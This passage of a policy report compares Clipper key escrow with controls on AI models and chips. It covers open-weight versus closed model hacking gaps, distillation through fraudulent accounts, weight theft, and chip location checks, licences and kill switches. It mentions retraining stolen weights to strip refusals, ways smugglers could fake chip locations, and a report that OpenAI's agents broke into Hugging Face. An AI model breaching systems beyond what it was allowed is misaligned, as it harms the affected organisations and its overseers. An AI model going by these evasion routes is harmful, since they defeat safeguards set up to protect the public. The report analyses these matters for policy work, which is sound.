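SpeechMap's point about secrecy is sound. Its further claim that Anthropic could no longer loosen the cybersecurity filters looks weaker now that the company has done so, although the public does not know whether officials had to agree. SpeechMap's early tests found that the new filters changed the response to only a small share of its questions.

A company may do better by challenging the government's motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. That ruling did not cover the export letter, which Kessler attributed to the risks of the models. But a company that could prove an export letter was retaliation for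 its own speech would not have to persuade a court that a model's answers are speech.

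## Open-weight models, copying and theft as limits on hosted control

A customer cut off by a provider can download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission. Similarly, people who disliked Clipper in the 1990s could use free encryption software such as PGP, which ran on any PC. They gave up no strength by doing so, since PGP used a 128-bit key and Clipper an 80-bit one. Open-weight models, by contrast, usually trail the best hosted ones by some months, and the strongest need expensive hardware. But an open-weight model is useful to one person alone, whereas encryption software worked only if the other person had it too.

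### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The estimate is the average time between the two dates.

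The result depends on what counts as clearly better. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open models. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the 5% rule could treat the two as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

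The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private tests may overstate it, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

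*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability separately. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

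The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test cannot show how either model would do against a well-defended company. AISI treats this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

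Open-weight models still trailed closed models at hacking in the autumn. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap in general ability looked smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model on 3 December, had the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

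| Measurement | What it covered | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many general tests | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI, 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Combined hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
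| Raschka, December 2026 | Another general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Open models can trail closed ones by months on average but by much less on a particular task. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that two Chinese open models matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. The Israeli firm A Security ran that test with its own software directing the models and included no Anthropic model, so the result is weak evidence of who leads overall.

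These comparisons also mostly leave out safeguards. The hospital engineer cannot get an exploit from Fable 5.2, however capable it is. An open model that is six months behind but does not refuse is more useful to her, and equally to a criminal. For work that providers block, open models may be more useful than hosted ones to unvetted users.

### What it costs to run one

Running a large model at home takes far more computing power than running PGP did. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, or weights, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Storing them at one byte each takes 320 gigabytes of memory. Using half a byte each reduces that to 160 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A top consumer graphics card holds 32 gigabytes, so a user would need at least five, and more to leave room for the text the model is working on.

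Alec Muffett's *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* describes enthusiasts running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up about 336 gigabytes, so running it on one of these PCs requires much heavier compression or slower memory. This may be enough for a hobbyist, but not for a company that needs quick answers all day. A person with one good graphics card would do better with a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer cards matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

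Most users can avoid buying hardware by paying a company to host an open model. That company can read and filter their requests, as Anthropic can with Fable. But the model's developer can't make every host do so, and if one host turns users away, they can go to another or rent machines and install the weights themselves.

Hosted open models are often cheaper than closed ones. At the developers' advertised prices, each full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also made much less progress. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American models to Chinese open ones.

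Clipper's rivals were also cheaper. But encryption software cost a company almost nothing per copy, whereas a company that switches to an open model still has to pay for the electricity and hardware, or the rented computing, needed for every answer.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also lose control of a model without releasing it. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a hosted model's answers. The rival doesn't get the weights and still needs chips and a reasonably good starting model, but it can skip some of the research and spending that went into the hosted model.

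Developers began to describe this publicly in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In February 2026 Google reported a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might legitimately reach that number, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts.

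These are accusations by competitors, and outsiders cannot check the account data. They also do not show how much the copied answers helped. The Chinese companies also do their own research, and a developer needs more than a record of questions and answers to train a strong model.

Copying probably works least well for the abilities a provider blocks. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it did better than GLM-5.2 on hacking but far worse than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains the shortfall. This may be because a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few to learn from. If so, the filters on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as blocking individual requests. But Kimi K3's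 safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, so anyone could use whatever it did learn.

Providers can limit how much one account may ask, look for accounts that act together, and withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a rival can learn more from it than from the final answer. Each of these measures also affects honest customers.

### Stealing the weights

A developer would lose more control if its weights were stolen than if its model were distilled, because the thief would have the actual model. The thief would not get the filters, which run on the provider's servers. The stolen model would keep its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The thief would still need enough hardware to run the model.

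The weights are a file, and even a large one can be copied quickly. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 320 gigabytes would take about 43 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from its storage systems to one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 30 days, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic described limits on outgoing traffic among its new protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but did not claim that the protections would stop the most capable state-backed attackers. RAND, a research organisation, had advised developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people reach them and watch for dishonest employees.

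The best-known leaks came from people who already had a copy. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Hosted access removes this risk because customers never receive a copy of the model.

Developers have published little about thefts from their own servers, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A copied file is as easy to miss as a copied escrow key, and a developer that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it.

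### Whether the secret can last

Muffett, a security engineer who has worked with Unix since 1985, thinks protecting weights will matter less and less. He compares the effort to past attempts to control the Unix operating system, cryptography, and pirated music and films. AT&T let universities have the Unix source code under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms and passed copies around by hand. By about 1995 the open-source system Linux had become a credible replacement, and Unix companies found that their secrets no longer protected them. Muffett expects AI companies that rely on secrecy and regulation to lose to rivals that publish, as the Unix companies did.

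His comparison fits open-weight models well, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It fits hosted models less well, because universities had the Unix code and record buyers had the music to copy, while a customer of Fable receives only the model's answers.

The strongest reply is that a stolen or published model would let people use its existing abilities, but would not by itself let them make the next model. Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, accepts that weights spread as freely as encryption software did. But anyone with a published cipher could write a new encryption program on a home computer, whereas training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, wired closely together, for months. Volunteers cannot pool home computers over the internet to do it, because the chips have to exchange enormous amounts of data constantly.

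Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Yet Chinese companies make the leading open models and are only months behind. Limited access to chips seems to delay rivals rather than exclude them, and Chinese companies have chosen to publish much of what they make.

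Muffett's own dates also support hosting. By his account, Unix took about twenty years to lose its hold, from roughly 1975 to 1995. Providers that restrict hacking tools need to keep them secret only long enough for defenders to use them first, which is far less than twenty years.

### The argument that restriction backfires

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could also make people less safe, particularly in poorer countries, by driving them to models that nobody supervises. Gomes cites research that found large public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models need. People elsewhere can use small open models on local machines or send their data to foreign companies. If governments restrict the open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use unapproved tools, smuggled chips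 and providers beyond the reach of Western rules, and regulators would then know less about what people were doing.

His evidence supports the general idea that people evade controls better than it supports the specific prediction that they will move to models without a provider. American prosecutors have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. A survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69% of their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. But those were public tools, and many were hosted by companies that can still monitor their use.

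An attack in July 2026 provides better evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the company defended itself with GLM-5.2. Cybernews reports that Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, said Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed models. Restrictions meant to help defenders had left Hugging Face with a weaker tool.

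Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

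Both can be right, because the restrictions affect different people. Careful criminals already have reason to avoid a provider that keeps records, so filters probably have little effect on which model they choose. Less careful attackers do use hosted models and sometimes get caught. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had detected a Chinese state-backed group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had closed the group's accounts. If the group had used an open model, no provider would have been watching. The case for hosted control is therefore strongest when honest users can get what they need from hosted models, which is the purpose of trusted-access programmes. Gomes similarly thinks affordable, monitored services would keep more people where regulators can check what happens, though not those who set out to evade regulators.

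### What four months are worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The benefit depends on what defenders accomplish in that time.

Suppose a company gives vetted users a tool for finding software flaws on 1 January, and an open model matches it on 1 May. A widely used program contains 400 serious flaws that either could find. The vetted users find 80% of them, or 320, and the program's maintainers fix 90% of those by 1 May, which leaves 112 flaws in the latest version. How much the fixes help depends on how many people install that version.

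| | Program that updates itself | Program on hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Machines updated by 1 May | 95% | 20% |
| Flaws on an updated machine | 112 | 112 |
| Flaws on a machine without the update | 400 | 400 |
| Average per machine | 126 | 342 |
| Reduction from the head start | 68% | 14% |

The figures are invented, but they show why the last step matters so much. With the same tool over the same four months, exposure falls by over two-thirds in one case and by a seventh in the other. Even 68% may overstate the benefit, since one remaining flaw can be enough for an attacker.

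The months help only if someone who can repair the software is among the vetted users or hears from them. That worked well for Firefox. In an early collaboration, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of people, according to Anthropic. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, with access to Mythos Preview, then fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous fourteen months. A volunteer project with two maintainers might not have time to act on the same reports.

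Mozilla can deliver security fixes more easily than many software makers because browsers update themselves. In *a year to fix security*, a blog post, the programmer jyn argues that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly and that the hard part is getting the repairs onto people's machines. Attackers can also use a fix to locate the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Digital Today reports that two other programs were attacked within 20 hours of a flaw being announced.

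Attackers with an older open model can therefore start before 1 May, as soon as the first fixes appear. A hospital that installs updates once a year could be worse off in February than it was in December, because its software would still have the flaws and more people would know about them. Early access helps most when maintainers ship a fix very soon after publishing it.

Finally, attackers must not gain the same ability earlier by theft, by deceiving the vetting staff or by building a private model. None of the published gap measurements can rule out such early access, because they count only models that companies have released.

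The record since Mythos Preview is mixed. Anthropic gave it to selected firms in April 2026. According to a post that Mediafax reproduces, thirteen large ones later disclosed about 120% more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more than 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic had chosen the thirteen, which may explain some of the difference, and disclosure counts don't measure whether users installed the fixes.

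Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the first open model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. More than a month after the weights came out, he had written that little had changed and that an open Mythos in April would have been fine. Later in October, researchers disclosed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, and emergency security teams were struggling to keep up. Lambert largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

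The October disclosures don't settle the question, since defenders using closed models also find and report flaws. If the early months prevented some attacks, the record wouldn't show them either, because nobody counts attempted break-ins that failed because a flaw was already fixed.

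## Control built into AI chips

Nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, but running or training one still takes chips. Only a few companies design the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia sells most of them. Some policymakers therefore want to keep some control over chips after Nvidia has sold them.

The immediate reason for proposals to build controls into AI chips is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers still took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. The proposals differ greatly in what they would make a chip do.

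| Proposal | What the chip would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reply to a timed signal, which shows roughly where it is | Working software exists, and Congress is close to requiring some check on exported chips |
| Attestation | Prove to a distant computer what software it is running | In use for the chip's own firmware, but not for customers' AI work |
| Renewable licence | Stop working unless it receives a new signed permit | Designs on paper, and a bill planned for 2027 |
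| Remote shutdown | Stop working on command | Left out of the main bill in Congress |

### Nvidia's appeal to Clipper

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. According to the Taipei Times (2025), it said it was worried about an American proposal to fit exported chips with tracking functions, though no such proposal had become law.

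Nvidia answered five days later, in English and Chinese, with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had any of these and argued that they never should. It noted that hospitals, air-traffic systems and carmakers rely on its products, and cited Clipper as a warning. According to Nvidia, researchers found flaws that could let malicious people tamper with Clipper, the scheme created central weak points, and the government's access destroyed users' confidence.

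The first of these claims is historically wrong. The flaw that Matt Blaze found let users evade police access but did not expose anyone's calls. A similar flaw in a chip control would help a smuggler evade it without harming an honest owner. Nvidia's point about central weak points is much stronger, because Clipper's store of keys did endanger its users, and some chip controls would also depend on a few very valuable keys.

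Nvidia also had money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited Beijing that July to ease the tensions holding up its Chinese sales. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that since 2022 the company had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding its export-compliance team, which had about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees.

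None of this makes Nvidia's argument wrong, but its statement was mostly about switches that could disable a chip remotely. Those are easier to argue against than location checks, which were all that the bills then before Congress would have required. Nvidia's only response to the comparison with finding a lost phone was that phone features were acceptable because they were optional and under the user's control.

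### Finding where a chip is

The usual location check times a chip's reply to a trusted server instead of using satellites. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled no more than 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server.

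The real distance is usually much shorter than this limit. Light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment along the way adds delays. Each extra millisecond raises the limit by 150 km, so timing replies from a distant server narrows down the chip's location very little. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a method that uses several reference servers around the world. Each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

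On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore. If an exporter declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia, a server in Singapore can check by timing the chip's signed reply. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

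A smuggler who got the secret key out of the chip could defeat the check by having a computer in Malaysia sign replies for a chip in China. Altering the software that runs the check might also work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports location checks, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter large projects, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That would take effort, although a trick that works on one chip might be easy to repeat on the rest.

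Even a genuine reply gives only a rough position. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always enough near a border. The position also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the Commerce Department adopted a separate rule against some of these rentals in November 2026.

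### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025 (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips abroad within a year of enactment, according to the main provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable with the techniques available at enactment.

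The definition of a mechanism is broad, covering software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits of the building where the chips are supposed to be. The department would choose among them, so it could in principle carry out the Act without changing any chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, considers this flexibility an advantage. Data centres that stay off the internet for security could use audits, and companies rather than the government would show where the chips were.

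Rehman, who has no legal training, makes a good practical objection to the audits. Periodic audits might be announced in advance, which could give a dishonest operator time to rearrange its building. Huang argued in 2025 that diverting chips was implausible because the servers were as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with using forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle such systems into China.

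The Act would not let anyone turn off a diverted chip. Before Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, introduced the bill, Reuters reported that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft that the Center for Strategic and International Studies examined in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* instead prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off more invasive controls until officials had studied them.

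The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has said that Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private, responding in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it. Foster is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia was already supplying software that could report a chip's location.

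By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. The administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). Support had grown after reports about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American prosecutors were investigating over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows export law.

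On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law this month with its one-year deadline intact, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027.

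### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025, four months after invoking Clipper, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. The software measures the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025). Nvidia described the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service to help data centres monitor their chips. Customers would install a program that could read data from the chips but not change how they worked, and they could inspect its source code.

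On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, but gave no starting date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. At the time, it covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

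The new rule partly conflicts with the 2025 statement, in which Nvidia defended software that users could choose and control. A neocloud in Singapore will no longer have that choice if it wants to stay an Nvidia customer. The rule is consistent with Nvidia's other limit, because the software cannot shut anything down.

Supporters of location checks answer the Clipper comparison by arguing that a chip's location reveals nothing about its owner's work. A Clipper unit key could be used to decrypt conversations, whereas the signed reply a chip sends to a timing signal contains no prompts, files or model weights.

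Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia's cloud figures on power use, processor activity and network traffic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist Samar Ansari describes classifiers that used similar figures to tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. The operators in that test were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on operators trying to hide their work. Still, the result suggests that monitoring data could reveal when a company was training a model, even though its files stayed private. A government that wanted only the chip's location would not need this data.

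### Proving what a chip is running

Fleet Intelligence can also check that nobody has tampered with a chip, a process called attestation. Nvidia explains the steps:

1. The program on the customer's server asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. A service run by Nvidia compares them with the values it expects for that version.
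4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard.

The service repeats the check daily or on request. It works on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation.

A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, but not which model the chip is running or whether a company is training something it promised not to train. A treaty limiting AI training would need that kind of proof, and Ansari finds that the tools for it are among the least developed.

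Ansari sorted 20 proposed hardware controls by how close they were to use, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies can already supply billing records that show who rented how many chips, and power meters can reveal a large computing site, though not what it is computing. Counting a chip's operations securely still requires research and development. Existing Nvidia chips have counters that record operations and memory use, but they were designed for finding faults, and he considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

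The most ambitious alternative is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor would have access to every instruction and all data passing to and from the chip. It could check a rule locally, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and report only whether the owner had complied.

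Its designers want the system to be fully open source so that buyers and foreign governments could examine it. Several countries could also share control over changes to the rules. These are good answers to two complaints about Clipper, its secret cipher and its American key holders. But nobody has built a working version. A processor that inspects all the traffic might also slow the chip down, and Ansari notes that the published papers contain no estimate of how much.

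### Licences that run out

Petrie has separately designed a chip that needs regular permission to work. Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, would each hold an allowance that fell with every authorised computation. When the allowance ran out, the blocks would switch off essential circuits until the chip received a new licence with a valid digital signature. Each block would generate a random number that the new licence had to match, so no licence could be reused.

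Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

A licence measured in operations would limit how much work the chips did, but not what kind of work. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a format common in AI work, so a licence for 10^21 operations would last one chip about 11.6 days at full speed. Together, 10,000 chips with such licences could perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The count would be the same whether the chips trained one very large model or answered millions of customers' questions.

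Foster plans to return to licences next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), his new bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The secure hardware for this could be years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If the companies started now, the controls would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then other countries may be making more of their own advanced chips, which would weaken any rule that depended on a few suppliers.

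### Shutting a chip down

A chip with a remote shutdown switch would run until it received a shutdown command, so a smuggler could probably defeat the switch by keeping the chip off the internet. A chip that needed a licence would stop when the licence expired, even if it were offline.

Licences are riskier than shutdown switches in ordinary use, because an honest owner loses service if the licensing office has a technical failure, closes or refuses to renew. A shutdown switch does nothing until someone sends the command, but anyone who stole the means to send it could stop a large number of machines at once. Nvidia compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. With a licence, the car would stop unless the dealer kept releasing the brake.

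The US government can already make a provider withdraw a hosted model, as it did with Fable 5. A shutdown switch in AI chips would extend that power to customers' own machines and any model they run on them, including open-weight models.

### Which of Clipper's problems carry over

The four proposals share Clipper's problems to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Secret design | Single master control | Foreign distrust | Added cost |
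|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Avoidable | A thief could fake locations | Moderate | Low |
| Attestation | Avoidable | A thief could vouch for altered chips | Moderate, higher if it covers customers' work | Low for firmware, unknown for training |
| Renewable licence | Avoidable | A thief could license smuggled chips, and the issuer could stop honest owners | High | Small in chip area, plus the cost of issuing licences |
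| Remote shutdown | Avoidable | A thief could stop other people's chips | Very high | Probably small in the chip, but large if someone misused it |

Clipper could enforce escrow only while Skipjack stayed secret, but AI chip controls depend much less on secrecy. A smuggler who reads the published design of a location check still can't make an advanced chip, so he has to get around the check on one he bought. Only the keys need to stay secret. Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program, though not the design of its chips.

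The most serious problem for licences is that one private key could control every chip. In Petrie's design, the factory writes the public key that checks licences permanently into the chip. If a thief stole the matching private key, nobody could replace the public key in chips already in use. Clipper had the same problem. The issuer could require signatures from several separate bodies, much as Clipper needed two agencies to release a key. That would make theft harder, but it would also let any one of those bodies stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

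Cost matters less for controls on AI chips than it did for Clipper, which had to compete with cheap software that did the same job. CSET found that timing signals were the cheapest way to check a chip's location, according to Infobae, and Nvidia does not charge for Fleet Intelligence. A control that used half a percent of a chip's transistors would not drive away many buyers, because few other companies sell comparable chips.

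Foreign distrust is harder to remove, because the Act would apply only to chips abroad. American officials offered Clipper first to their own citizens, who could vote and sue. Under the Act, the owners of a data centre in Malaysia would have to accept checks that an American competitor would not. China's complaint about the H20 shows that a government can suspect a chip contains a control even when the manufacturer denies it, and a buyer who cannot inspect the circuits cannot easily settle the question. Publishing a design helps only if the buyer can confirm that the chip matches it.

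Ansari suggests tamper-evident hardware as the standard, which would show inspectors that someone had interfered with it, rather than hardware that no state could break into. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Such inspections need the host country's agreement, and countries that the export rules are meant to keep the chips from have little reason to agree.

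## Key escrow and structured access compared part by part

Clipper put a government-controlled part inside a customer's phone, and the proposed chip controls would do something similar to a data centre's hardware. A hosted AI model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider needs no tamper-proof chip to control it. The table compares a Clipper phone with three ways of getting an AI model. Its last column assumes that users run the model on their own machines.

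| | Clipper phone | API-only access | Trusted-access programme | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user does not get | Sole control of the key, or the cipher's design | The weights, or help with blocked tasks | The weights, or help with a shorter list of blocked tasks | Often the training data |
| Who holds the key or the weights | NIST and the Treasury, with one component of each key apiece | The provider | The provider, with US officials helping to review some applicants | Anyone who downloads them |
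| What the user gives up | Secrecy from the government | Secrecy from the provider, and any guarantee of keeping the model | The same, plus proof of identity and details of their work | Some months of progress, and money for hardware |
| Who can read user content | Police, once both agencies release a key | The provider's servers, every time, and sometimes its staff | The same, sometimes with closer monitoring | Nobody else |
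| What triggers intervention | An official's certification that a wiretap is lawful | A classifier's flag, a broken rule or a government order | The same, though the classifiers allow more | Nothing after the download |
| What a single failure exposes | One agency's files, nothing; both agencies' files and the family key, every registered phone's recorded calls | Stolen weights, the model without its filters; stolen records, customers' recent requests | A stolen account, the looser safeguards until the provider closes it | One release puts the model's harmful abilities in anyone's hands for good |
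| Whether the holder can withdraw access | No | Yes, within hours | Yes, within hours | No |
| How good the alternative is | Software at least as strong and nearly free | Open models, months behind but without the filters | The same | Hosted models, months ahead but filtered |

### Why refusing costs more today

Clipper failed in the market, while hosted models have hundreds of millions of users. This is largely because Clipper's rivals offered encryption that was at least as strong, whereas open models are usually weaker than hosted ones.

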